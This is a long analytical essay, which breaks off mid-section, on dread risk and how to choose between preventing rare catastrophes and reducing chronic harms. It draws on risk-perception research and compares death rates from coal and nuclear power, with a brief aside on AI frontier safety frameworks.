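# Dread Risk and the Choice Between Preventing Rare Catastrophes and Reducing Chronic Harms

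## Two kinds of harm and how to judge a priority between them

Some hazards, such as nuclear accidents, pandemics and terrorist attacks, kill rarely but in large numbers. Others, such as air pollution, road crashes and diabetes, kill a few people at a time, every day. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s why people fear the rare disasters more, even when the everyday hazards kill as many people or more, and this fear sometimes shapes public budgets. The question is when it is reasonable to spend more on preventing an event that may never happen than on reducing a harm that happens every day. Sometimes it clearly is. For example, a city that has never flooded may still be right to build a sea wall. In other cases, fear has set the priorities and diverted money that could have saved lives. To tell these cases apart, we need to define a few terms and compare many figures.

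The psychologist Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, defines a dread risk as a low-probability event that kills many people at one point in time. He contrasts it with preventable medical errors, which killed 44,000 to 98,000 patients a year in US hospitals, according to an estimate published in 2000. Those patients died separately, and Gigerenzer expects that few people would avoid hospitals even after learning the figure. Such deaths are a chronic harm, which occurs continually in small, separate losses that are large only in total.

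### The feeling and the event

Dread, by contrast, is the feeling that a hazard is uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. It needs a different name from the event because psychologists measure the two on separate rating scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated a well-known 1978 study in which people rated 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. One seven-point scale ran from chronic, for risks that kill people one at a time, to catastrophic, for risks that kill large numbers at once. Another ran from risks that people have learned to live with to risks that they dread "on the level of a gut reaction".

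A hazard can therefore rank high on one scale and low on the other. Cancer kills people one at a time, yet it ranks high on dread, according to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, which lists "catastrophic vs. chronic" and "the dread factor" separately. The list also includes the example of being eaten alive by a shark, a horrible death that involves only one victim. Conversely, a town may live untroubled for decades below an unsafe dam.

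The term "dread risk" is ambiguous because researchers who work with rating scales also use it for a cluster of ratings that tend to go together (lack of control, fatal and catastrophic effects, gut fear). Keeping "dread" for the feeling and "dread risk" for the event makes it harder to confuse the claim that a hazard could kill many people at once with the claim that people are merely frightened of it. Officials may give priority to a dread risk without feeling any particular dread, and any dread they do feel does not settle whether the event is worth preventing.

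### Two hazards with the same expected loss

Suppose that Hazard A kills 1,000 people every year, one at a time. Hazard B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and in all other years it kills nobody. The expected loss of a hazard is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its loss. Hazard A has only one outcome, so its expected loss is simply 1,000 deaths a year. For Hazard B the sum is:

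(1/1,000 × 1,000,000) + (999/1,000 × 0) = 1,000 deaths a year

The two hazards have the same expected loss, but they will almost never look equal to the people who live with them. If each year's chance is independent of the last, the probability that B kills no one in n years is 0.999 to the power n, or about 99% for a decade, 95% for fifty years and 90% for a century. Over that century, A kills 100,000 people. Judged by expected loss, someone who goes by the record will underestimate B by putting its danger at zero, while someone who pictures a million dead may overestimate it by putting it far above A's.

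The tie also depends on B's annual probability, which nobody can look up in past records. B's expected loss is 100 deaths a year if that probability is 1 in 10,000, and 10,000 if it is 1 in 100. The break-even probability, at which B's expected loss equals A's, is 1 in 1,000, and experts who disagree only modestly about rare events can easily fall on either side of it. An analyst can count death certificates for A, but may have only models, near misses and argument for B.

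People also don't have to be indifferent when expected losses are equal. Expected loss counts a million deaths at once the same as a million deaths spread over a thousand years, and a person might reject that. Catastrophe aversion means giving one loss of N lives more weight than N separate losses of one life. Whether it is justified is a question about values, and someone who holds the view after thinking it through has a reason to put B first that isn't based on panic.

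### What "bias" has to mean

Critics of spending on rare catastrophes often call it a bias. That charge can be tested only if "bias" means more than that the critic would have spent the money differently. The psychologist Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, makes the general point that researchers need criteria for good judgment before they can find out what makes judgments better or worse. An estimate of a city's population can be judged against the true figure, but a priority between preventing rare catastrophes and reducing chronic harms has no right answer of that kind, since it depends partly on what people value.

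One workable criterion is that a priority is a bias if the people who hold it could not defend it once someone had laid out the probabilities, the sizes of the losses, the values at stake and the side effects. Some decision theorists use a similar criterion for rationality. To defend the priority, people must give reasons that they would also accept in other cases. Repeating that a million deaths would be terrible does not count, because everyone already agrees about that. Two people with different values can meet this criterion with opposite priorities, which seems right because a charge of bias is supposed to be about faulty judgment.

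People sometimes clearly give too little weight to how likely a harm is. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes an experiment in which people said what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. Those facing a 1% chance of the shock offered a median of $7, and those facing a 99% chance offered $10, only $3 more for a risk 99 times as large. When the threat was a $20 penalty instead, people offered 18 times as much at the higher probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser call the weak response to the shock's probability "probability neglect". They saw a similar pattern when they asked Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Given a plain description of the cancer, the students offered an average of $241 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $59 to remove a risk of 1 in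 1,000,000. Given a gruesome description, they offered averages of $250 and $211 for the same two risks.

The student groups were small, and in both experiments each person saw only one probability, so the inconsistency appears only when the groups are compared. Still, it is hard to imagine anyone defending the rule implied by the shock answers, that avoiding a near certainty of pain is worth only three dollars more than avoiding a remote chance of it.

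Unequal concern about hazards with equal death tolls is much weaker evidence of bias. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* (Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic, 2013) compares an event that kills 100 people at once with one that kills 10 people a year for 10 years. Bodemer and his colleagues argue that fearing the sudden event more is not a bias, though researchers often treat it as one because the totals match. Their reason is that a population loses both the later years of those who die and the children they would have had. Their simplest model has 40 people in four generations. Either a sudden event kills five young adults in the first time step, or a continuous hazard kills one in each of five steps. The population falls to 30 in both cases, but with the sudden event it loses 20 more people-years before the two paths meet. Larger simulations, including one based on the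 2010 US population, gave mostly the same result.

This is the right sort of defense because other people can check it, though checking also narrows its scope considerably. In the small model, each death leaves the population two people smaller at every later step, and the continuous hazard delays its five deaths by zero, one, two, three and four steps. Those delays total ten steps, and two people times ten steps gives the gap of 20 people-years. The whole gap therefore comes from the sudden deaths happening sooner. If the sudden event were equally likely to fall in any of the five steps, the gap would average out to zero. Hazard B is like that, since it may strike in any year. The model is a reason to fear a massacre today more than a slow toll that starts today, but a much weaker reason to put B ahead of A.

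Explaining where a fear comes from does not by itself justify acting on it. The University of Exeter's *Scientists find evolutionary explanation for “irrational” Dread Risk behaviour* describes a mathematical model in which individuals who avoid anything that might kill much of their extended family leave more copies of their genes, even when the alternative is more dangerous to themselves. That may well explain why travelers choose to drive after an air disaster. But leaving more copies of one's genes would be an odd reason for a traveler to give for driving, and an even less suitable basis for a transport ministry's decisions.

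### Total harm and preventable harm

Spending that tracks public fear looks like stronger evidence of bias, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once found this pattern in its own work. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 of its senior managers and staff compared 31 environmental problems by the risk remaining after existing controls. The problems they judged most serious were not necessarily the ones Congress and the agency were attacking hardest. According to *Reducing Risk* (1990), a review of that exercise by EPA's Science Advisory Board, official attention matched what the public believed to be dangerous.

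Fear may have caused the mismatch between risk and spending, but such a mismatch can also arise because money goes where it can do some good. Ranking problems by size cannot show which explanation is right. Someone allocating money needs to know how much harm an extra unit of effort would prevent.

Hazards A and B show how much the harm prevented by extra spending can differ from a hazard's total expected harm. Suppose an agency has an extra $10 million a year. It has already taken the cheap measures against A, so the money would prevent only 5 of the 1,000 annual deaths. It has done little against B, so the same sum would lower the yearly chance of disaster by a twentieth, from 1 in 1,000 to 0.95 in 1,000, and prevent 50 expected deaths a year. The money should go to B because it would prevent ten times as many expected deaths there, even though the two hazards have the same expected toll.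 Now suppose instead that nobody knows how to make B less likely, while better ambulances would cut A's toll by a twentieth. The money should then go to A, even if B's expected loss turns out to be five times larger than previously thought.

The total harm from each hazard still matters, though less directly, because it caps what any program could prevent and because a large harm that nobody has worked on probably has some cheap remedies left. But as spending on one hazard grows, each further dollar usually prevents less harm, so the sensible division tends to fund both, and the dispute is then about which should get the next dollar.

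The Science Advisory Board's first recommendation told EPA to target its efforts "on the basis of opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", since the country had already taken the most obvious steps against the most obvious problems. The Illinois Municipal Review (1990) reported that agency officials wanted resources to go where they would do the most good, which meant considering the feasibility and cost of each fix as well as the risk of the problem. Yet the board's fifth recommendation, on budgets, told EPA to focus on the problems "that pose the most serious risks", which ranks problems by their total risk. The two instructions agree only when the biggest risks are also the ones that money can most readily reduce. A committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers mixed them in a single list, so the confusion is probably common.

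### The checks in order

To find out whether a priority for a rare catastrophe is sound, an analyst can take these steps.

1. Measure the fear, to learn whether the people who set the priority, or the public they answer to, actually feel dread of the hazard.
2. Count the losses that each hazard has already caused, in the same units and over comparable periods.
3. Estimate the tail, meaning the probability and size of losses larger than any on record, because where the distribution has a heavy tail a few very large events make up much of the expected total.
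4. Count the harm that people do by avoiding the hazard, as when travelers afraid of hijackers drive and die on the road (this is risk substitution, taking on one risk by avoiding another).
5. Justify any extra weight for large losses, with a reason that its supporters would accept for other hazards too.
6. Look for the opposite error, in which an institution neglects a catastrophe because it has not happened yet.

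A high dread score on the first check is a reason to continue with the others, but it does not show that anyone has judged wrongly. Stopping early can be misleading. For example, after a century without a catastrophe, the second check would show 100,000 deaths from A and none from B, and only the third would restore the tie. The results then go into the marginal comparison, which also takes into account each remedy's cost and likely effect.

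### Why the question arises for AI

Several companies that build the most capable AI models publish a frontier safety framework, a set of rules for testing those models for severe risks and safeguarding them. The frameworks focus on catastrophic harm, such as help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. In this respect the companies are like someone who gives priority to Hazard B, which raises the question of how they handle the smaller harms that AI may do every day.

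Governments have begun to list AI among chronic risks as well. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* includes the "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" among 26 such risks, which it defines as longer-term challenges that erode the economy, community, way of life or national security. The analysis found conventional estimates of probability and impact less effective for these risks, so chronic harms, like rare catastrophes, are hard to quantify. Chronic risks can also make emergencies more likely and more serious, according to the analysis. Hazards A and B were defined as independent, but an analyst cannot assume that AI's chronic and catastrophic risks are.

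## How dread is measured and what it predicts

Research on how the public weighs different dangers began in 1969 with the engineer Chauncey Starr, who used statistics on deaths and spending instead of asking people. He assumed that society had, by trial and error, reached an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of each activity, so the statistics would show which risks people accept. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein summarize in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Starr concluded that the risk people accept from an activity grows roughly with the cube of its benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities such as skiing as from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives.

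Both conclusions depend on Starr's assumption. People may live beside a polluting factory because they don't know about the fumes or can't afford to move, but his method still counts them as accepting the risk. Doubts about such assumptions led a group of psychologists in Oregon, including Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, to ask people directly.

### From ratings to two factors

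A 1978 questionnaire on 30 activities and technologies went to 76 people, all members of the League of Women Voters or their spouses. Some participants judged the risk of dying from each one, giving the least risky a score of 10 and scoring the others in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice the risk. The rest rated benefits the same way. Everyone then said how many times safer each activity or technology ought to be, or how many times riskier it could acceptably become.

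Finally, they rated all 30 on nine seven-point scales. Two were the scales for dread and catastrophic potential. The others covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or later, how well the people exposed to it understand it, how well scientists understand it, whether personal skill can avert it, how new it is, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

The researchers then averaged the answers, which gave each hazard one number per scale. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey in 2013, nuclear power averaged 5.28 for dread and 5.97 for catastrophic potential, while motor vehicles averaged 2.56 and 4.10. Surgery, like cancer, ranked high on dread (4.58) but low on catastrophic potential (2.28).

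Many of these averages rise and fall together. For example, hazards that seem new also tend to seem poorly understood. Factor analysis finds the weighted combinations of the scales that account for the most variation between hazards, and in 1978 two combinations accounted for 80% of it. The larger one became known as unknown risk. A hazard scores high on it if people see it as new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science. The smaller one is the dread factor, also called dread risk.

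In 1978, Fischhoff and his colleagues called the dread factor "severity", and it mainly reflected how likely a mishap was to be fatal. Ratings of gut dread correlated about equally with both factors in that study. Later surveys, with more hazards and more rating scales, produced the familiar version, which also includes lack of control and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Slovic's article *Perception of risk* (1987) brought this research to the readers of *Science* and argued that well-intended safety policies may fail if officials do not understand how people respond to risk.

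Even the familiar version of the dread factor mixes a feeling with beliefs about an event, so an analyst who wants to know whether a priority stems from fear has to look at the dread scale as well as the factor.

### Lay and expert rankings

The dread factor is the most important one for predicting what lay people think of a hazard. Slovic and colleagues report that the higher a hazard scores on it, the riskier people judge the hazard to be, the more they want its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they want. Experts' judgments follow the factors much less closely and mostly track how many people a hazard kills in an average year.

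The best-known evidence comes from comparing three lay groups, 95 people in all, with a group of experts. The table shows how each group ranked some of the 30 hazards, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
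| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

Lay people disagreed among themselves about nuclear power, which members of the Active Club, a business and professional group, ranked eighth. The top row therefore doesn't show a simple split between the public and the experts, though people often cite it as proof of one. The expert column is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it comes from 15 people who worked on risk in fields as different as law and biochemistry, and few of them can have known much about all 30 hazards.

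When researchers ask lay people how many people each hazard kills in a year, their answers look somewhat like the technical estimates. Their ratings of risk differ from their own death estimates because they also consider such things as catastrophic potential and the threat to future generations. Miscounting deaths is therefore not the main reason that lay people rate risks differently from experts.

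Part of the dispute over nuclear power was a factual disagreement about rare disasters. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that opponents expected a serious reactor accident within their lifetimes, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths. The industry thought such an accident extremely unlikely and expected its safety systems to limit the damage. Death counts from years without a serious accident cannot show which side was right.

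A later reanalysis, Gregory and Mendelsohn's *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (1993), separated dread from perceived risk, which many writers treat as the same thing. It used a survey in which 175 people had rated 90 hazards, but left out six, such as warfare and terrorism, that were outside the usual concerns of risk managers. Gregory and Mendelsohn estimated how strongly each characteristic of a hazard was associated with dread and with perceived risk, holding the other characteristics constant. An increase of one standard deviation in expected deaths was associated with an increase of 0.38 standard deviations in perceived risk, but only 0.08 in dread, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They concluded that expected deaths do not explain dread at all, so making a technology statistically safer may do little to calm people.

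Their own robustness check weakens that conclusion. When they grouped the ratings and the death estimates into three levels (low, middle and high), the figure for dread rose to 0.23 and became statistically significant, while the figure for perceived risk rose to 0.62. Death estimates range from a handful to many thousands, so a few huge values can dominate the original calculation. Dread probably does depend on expected deaths, but much less than perceived risk does.

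The reanalysis also gives a reason not to add dread scores to a cost-benefit calculation. Hazards that bring people pleasure or economic gains got lower ratings for both dread and perceived risk, even though the questions were only about harm. Someone who subtracts a technology's benefits from its dread score may therefore be counting those benefits twice.

### Averages hide disagreement

All these results describe hazards, using ratings averaged over many people. They don't show that someone who dreads nuclear power more than her neighbor does will also think it riskier. The link between dread and perceived risk turns out to be much weaker across individuals than across hazards.

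In Slovic and colleagues' data from 95 lay participants, average dread and average perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68 across the 30 hazards. Among people rating the same hazard, the correlation between dread and perceived risk averaged 0.19. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure accounts for, so dread accounts for about 46% of the variation in perceived risk between hazards, but typically for only about 4% of the variation between people rating the same hazard.

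Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist and the method's most persistent critic, based his case on this gap. He argued that the standard set of scales explains only about a fifth of the variation in individuals' perceived risk, and that averaging had made the theory seem to explain far more than it did. Averaging does have this effect, because it cancels out careless answers and personal quirks and leaves the large, obvious contrast between hazards such as nuclear power and bicycles.

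Defenders of the theory reasonably reply that careless answers and some people's habit of avoiding the ends of a scale weaken any correlation between individuals. And if everyone dreads a hazard equally, dread cannot explain why some people think it riskier than others do, even if it is why they all think it risky. Gardner and colleagues deliberately sought out people who disagreed about nuclear power. Their 367 respondents included Sierra Club members, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers, and they found many of the same relationships between individuals. So the theory holds up as an account of why the public treats some classes of hazard differently from others, but it is a poor guide to what a particular minister or voter thinks.

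The questionnaire may also prompt concerns that people wouldn't raise themselves. When Earle and Lindell let people describe industrial hazards in their own words, nobody mentioned future generations, although people show concern about them when asked to rate it on a scale. Similarly, Johnson and Tversky found that people grouped homicide with war and terrorism when they compared hazards directly, even though its ratings on the standard scales were quite different. Before treating a high score as a deep public concern, an official should find out whether people raise the matter unprompted.

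Many of the original results held up 35 years later. Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans online, dropped eight who were clearly not reading the instructions, and used the original list of hazards and nearly the same questions. The ranking of perceived risks correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 ranking. Two factors again accounted for most of the variation (84%), and the dread factor's share had grown from 21% to 37%. Nuclear power still ranked highest on dread, but it had fallen to tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk. This is some evidence that people can get used to a technology and still dread it.

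However, perceived risk no longer reliably predicted the wish for more safety, and this matters most for policy. The correlation between them fell from 0.75 in one group and 0.66 in the other in 1978 to 0.25 and 0.19 in 2013, when neither was statistically significant. People gave handguns the highest risk score of all but, on average, judged the present level of risk to be about acceptable.

Perhaps this is because Americans had come to think of some large risks as a matter of personal choice. But the group that had judged risks also wanted skiing to be about 12 times safer, which is odd enough to suggest that many participants found the question confusing. The survey included only 75 people, too few to settle which explanation is right. A dread score is therefore fairly good evidence of how risky the public thinks a hazard is, but weaker evidence that the public wants the government to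 act.

### Vivid deaths and remote chances

Lay people can estimate deaths tolerably well, but they make systematic mistakes. In the classic demonstration, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) told college students and members of the League of Women Voters that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, then asked them to estimate annual deaths from 40 other causes. Slovic and colleagues report that people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. The typical estimate was 564 for tornadoes, which killed about 100 people a year, and under 1,500 for diabetes, which killed about 39,000. People also thought accidents killed as many people as disease, though disease killed about 15 times as many.

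They also ranked homicide well above diabetes, though diabetes killed about twice as many people. They underestimated both causes, but diabetes far more. Their typical estimate for homicide was about 5,600 deaths, against a true figure of nearly 19,000. When the researchers gave the 1,000 annual deaths from electrocution as a hint, instead of the 50,000 from car crashes, most estimates fell, some by a factor of five. The mistaken ranking is therefore better evidence of misjudgment than the size of the estimates.

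The usual explanation is availability. People judge how often something happens by how easily they can recall or imagine it, and murders are easier to recall than deaths from diabetes. Newspaper coverage probably contributes to this. Combs and Slovic counted the deaths reported in two newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts, and found about three times as many articles on homicide as on all disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates followed the coverage closely even after the researchers allowed for the true death rates. The direction of influence is less clear, since editors also print what their readers already find interesting.

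Besides availability, which concerns memory, a second explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people use their overall liking or disliking of a thing to answer several questions about it. Finucane, Slovic and colleagues tested this in 2000 by giving people information about only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power and two other technologies. Those who read that the benefits were large tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although they had read nothing about it. The lower dread that Gregory and Mendelsohn found for enjoyable hazards fits this account. But feeling doesn't explain everything, because Fox-Glassman and Weber found no correlation between average risk and average benefit across their 30 hazards.

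Probability neglect is the weak response to probability seen in the electric shock experiment. In Sunstein's account, people who feel a strong emotion focus on the bad outcome and give little attention to how likely it is. Dread is the obvious candidate for such an emotion, and it would explain why assurances that a disaster is very unlikely so often fail. If an engineer lists the ways buried nuclear waste could escape and shows that each is improbable, the audience may only think that there are more ways than they had realized.

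People can also treat a small probability as zero. Only about one car trip in 100,000 ends in a disabling injury, so going without a seat belt looks harmless each time. Over 50 years and 40,000 trips, the chance of at least one such injury is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000, or about 33%. In a pilot study, Slovic and colleagues found that people who considered the lifetime figure viewed seat belts more favorably than people who considered a single trip. They measured attitudes but not seat belt use. Still, the result suggests that people respond to probability when they see it in a form they can use, and that a lack of dread can also distort judgment.

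### The case that dread distorts policy

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, drew on this sort of research to argue that the public misjudges risks, Congress responds with detailed and rigid laws, and regulators fill the gaps in the science with cautious assumptions, with each reinforcing the others. One of his examples was a case from his own court, a dispute over $9.3 million of further cleanup at a waste dump in New Hampshire. The site was a swamp where no children played, and it was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. The extra cleanup would have raised that to 245 days.

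It's a good example of waste, but it doesn't show that dread caused the waste. An agency that pursues its own standard to an extreme could produce the same result even if the public weren't afraid. Breyer's remedy, a small, well-insulated group of expert civil servants who would set priorities across agencies, also assumes that the experts know the risks well enough.

Experts sometimes misjudge risks. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. Experienced car mechanics did little better than students at noticing that several major causes were missing from a diagram of reasons a car won't start. Leaving out a way that a system can fail makes the system look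 safer than it is.

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Sunstein explain how fear of a risk can spread from person to person. Suppose a resident who knows little about chemicals hears that a neighbor is worried about a nearby dump, and takes this as evidence of danger. A third resident hears two worried people and finds the danger more plausible. Doubters keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Reporters cover the growing alarm, which makes the danger easier to recall, and politicians respond to what now looks like a consensus. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade. Activists and companies can start or steer one deliberately. The paper's main cases include Love Canal, a New York neighborhood beside a buried chemical dump, and Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples.

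When people learn to worry from one another in a cascade, there is good reason to discount the number who are worried. Ten thousand worried residents may have no more information than the first few did. But the first few may have been right. A true report of a poisoned well can spread the same way, and so can doubts about a real danger, until nobody wants to be the one who complains. To show that a cascade led to a bad decision, a critic needs an estimate of the harm that does not depend on how the alarm spread.

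### The case that dread carries information

Researchers on the other side think that death counts leave out much of what matters about a hazard. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares news of an accident to a radio signal. The news passes through scientists, journalists, agencies, activists and friends, each of whom may strengthen or weaken parts of it. People then respond to what they hear, and their response has further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits, new regulations and distrust of similar technologies. The process can just as easily weaken a signal. The paper mentions indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious hazards that aroused little public interest.

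Public fear can shape expert risk assessments. In 1984 the EPA was dealing with ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on exposure through food and groundwater because the public was anxious about them, although it knew that leaded gasoline was also a significant source. The official assessment was therefore not a neutral check on public fear.

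The standard example of amplification is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It caused no immediate deaths, yet it led to stricter regulation, costlier construction and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. Kasperson and colleagues argue that an analysis limited to deaths and damage would have missed most of the accident's costs. They are right, but this is an awkward defense of dread, because many of those costs came from the reaction itself. If the costs of a reaction always count as part of the harm, any panic can be justified by the costs it creates. It is also unclear how a risk can be "amplified" if, as they maintain, there is no true risk apart from the social response to it.

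Slovic and his colleagues' stronger argument is that an accident can be a signal about the hazard. In one study in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents. Some involved familiar processes, such as a bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people. Others hinted at a wider problem, such as a partial reactor meltdown that kills one. The women rated suffering and grief higher when more people died. Their ratings of how worrying an accident was, and of how much effort should go into preventing another, rose with how much it revealed about the hazard and were unrelated to the number of deaths.

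Such a response can be perfectly rational. Suppose that engineers starting a reactor program are 90% sure that serious accidents will happen once in 20,000 reactor-years, and allow a 10% chance that the true rate is once in 1,000. One accident then happens in the first 500 reactor-years. The chance of exactly one accident in that time is about 2.4% at the low rate and 30% at the high rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the high rate is correct becomes:

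(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.024) = 0.58

Even if nobody died in the accident, the engineers should now think the high rate more likely than not, and expect about four times as many accidents as they did before. But a single bus crash should hardly change anyone's estimate, because millions of earlier trips have shown how often buses crash.

So alarm at an accident with few deaths need not be an error, but it is unclear whether people actually make anything like this calculation. In a second study, 78 students rated 30 hazards on how far an accident with one or two deaths would serve as a warning, and on how serious it would be. The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.94. Slovic and colleagues take this as support for the signal theory, but the students may have simply reported a single feeling twice. A better test would be whether people calm down after good news, such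 as decades of safe operation. Three Mile Island gives little reason to expect that they would, since some people took it as proof that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others took it as proof that the safety systems worked.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that dread expresses values as well. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's work that he wrote with Slovic and others, he objects that Sunstein treats fears as mistakes when they often reflect disagreements about how society should be organized. People with egalitarian values, for example, tend to see more danger in commerce and industry than people who prize individual enterprise. In a 2012 survey of 1,540 American adults, Kahan and colleagues found that people with different cultural values disagreed most about the danger of climate change when they scored highest on scientific literacy and skill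 with numbers.

That finding is evidence against the idea that dread is simply ignorance, but it gives less support to the view that governments should defer to dread. If two well-informed groups move apart on a question of fact, at least one of them must be using its knowledge badly. A government can respect an egalitarian's wish for a fairer distribution of danger without accepting her estimate of how likely a reactor is to melt down.

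Values used to defend dread should also be acceptable in other cases. One common defense is that a nuclear plant imposes its risk on people who did not choose it. But in Fox-Glassman and Weber's ratings of 30 hazards, ordinary electric power was the third most involuntary, after nuclear power and pesticides, and its average dread rating was 2.56, the same as for motor vehicles. Someone who objects to imposed risks on principle ought to be troubled by electric power too. Most people apparently are not, so involuntariness cannot be the whole reason for the dread. Catastrophic potential is a more promising reason, because nuclear power and electric power do differ on it in the ratings, but defending dread on that basis requires an estimate of how large and how likely the catastrophe is.

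People who think dread should count can openly state how much weight they give it. Slovic and colleagues describe an index of risk that Fischhoff, Watson and Hope designed for comparing energy technologies. It gives separate weights to deaths, illness, dread and unknown risk, and the ranking of the technologies changes with the weights. Critics can then say which weight they reject. This is better than an argument in which one side uses "risk" to mean deaths per year and the other uses it to mean something closer to "things we should not be doing". But a weight for dread is defensible only if people would still want it after learning the facts, and a one-off survey can't show that.

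People most often infer from a dread score that a priority which follows public fear must be a mistake, but neither side's evidence supports this. In 1976 the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed while its reservoir was filling for the first time. According to Slovic and colleagues, about 1 in 300 new dams failed at that stage, yet engineers did not usually calculate a probability of failure, and a congressional committee blamed the disaster on the builders' unwarranted confidence. If a survey beforehand had found that people in the valley strongly dreaded the dam, the builders could have cited it as proof that the residents were irrational. People living below a sound dam could have produced the same score, so someone would have had to examine the dams to tell the two cases apart.

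## Counting the deaths from nuclear power and from coal

Nuclear power is the most dreaded hazard in the rating surveys. Coal-fired power stations kill people mostly through fine particles that cause heart and lung disease. Because both generate electricity, they are a good case for the second check, counting losses in the same units. The world gets roughly four times as much electricity from coal as from reactors, so comparing total deaths would be misleading, and analysts divide the deaths by the electricity produced.

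Comparisons of nuclear power and coal usually count deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh). A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year, according to Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* A fair count includes accidents, pollution from normal operation, and the rest of the fuel chain, from the mine to the waste dump. It needs both accidents and routine pollution because accidents are the reason people fear reactors but account for very little of the harm from coal.

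### Deaths per terawatt-hour

The most widely used death rates come from Markandya and Wilkinson's *Electricity generation and health* (2007), which applied European methods for adding up health effects over a fuel's whole cycle. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) reuses those rates for fossil fuels but derives its own nuclear rate from the death tolls of Chernobyl and Fukushima. The two sources' matching fossil fuel rates are therefore not independent estimates.

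| Deaths per TWh | Accidents (Markandya and Wilkinson) | Pollution (Markandya and Wilkinson) | Total (Our World in Data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown coal | 0.12 | 32.6 | 32.7 |
| Coal | 0.12 | 24.5 | 24.6 |
| Oil | 0.03 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Natural gas | 0.02 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Nuclear | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

A large power plant with a capacity of one gigawatt, running 90% of the time, produces 1 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 7,884 gigawatt-hours a year, or about 7.9 TWh. The expected deaths from that output are:

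Coal: 7.9 × 24.6 = 194 a year

Nuclear: 7.9 × 0.03 = 0.24 a year, or about one every four years

Using Markandya and Wilkinson's own nuclear rate raises the reactor's figure to about 0.6 deaths a year, a small change compared with the uncertainty about coal. Their range for deaths from coal pollution is about 6 to 98 per TWh, so the same coal plant might kill from about 50 to nearly 800 people a year.

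Our World in Data considers the fossil fuel rates conservative because they are based on European plants with good pollution controls and on older models of the health effects of air pollution. The rates also exclude deaths from climate change, as Canary Media's *Chart* points out. Even a count of the whole fuel chain can be incomplete. For example, trains carry coal across the United States in uncovered cars, and *Health impact assessment of PM2.5 from uncovered coal trains* reports that earlier research had not examined the health effects of the dust.

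Another disputed choice is whether to count deaths or years of life lost. Particles from coal mostly kill older people, so counting lost years would probably narrow the gap between coal and nuclear power somewhat. But radiation-induced cancers usually take years or decades to appear, and many of the people who died after the Fukushima evacuation were elderly, so this change is unlikely to alter which fuel looks worse.

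### Tracing deaths to coal plants

Death certificates don't record pollution from power stations as a cause of death, so researchers have to infer coal's toll from patterns in large populations. The most detailed American attempt is *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman, Choirat and colleagues, 2023). The team studied sulfur dioxide from 480 coal-fired generating facilities, which turns into fine particles in the air. They used a computer model and daily weather data to track each facility's emissions and estimate how much reached each ZIP code. They then compared these exposures with records from Medicare, the public insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over, which included 32.5 million deaths from 1999 to 2016.

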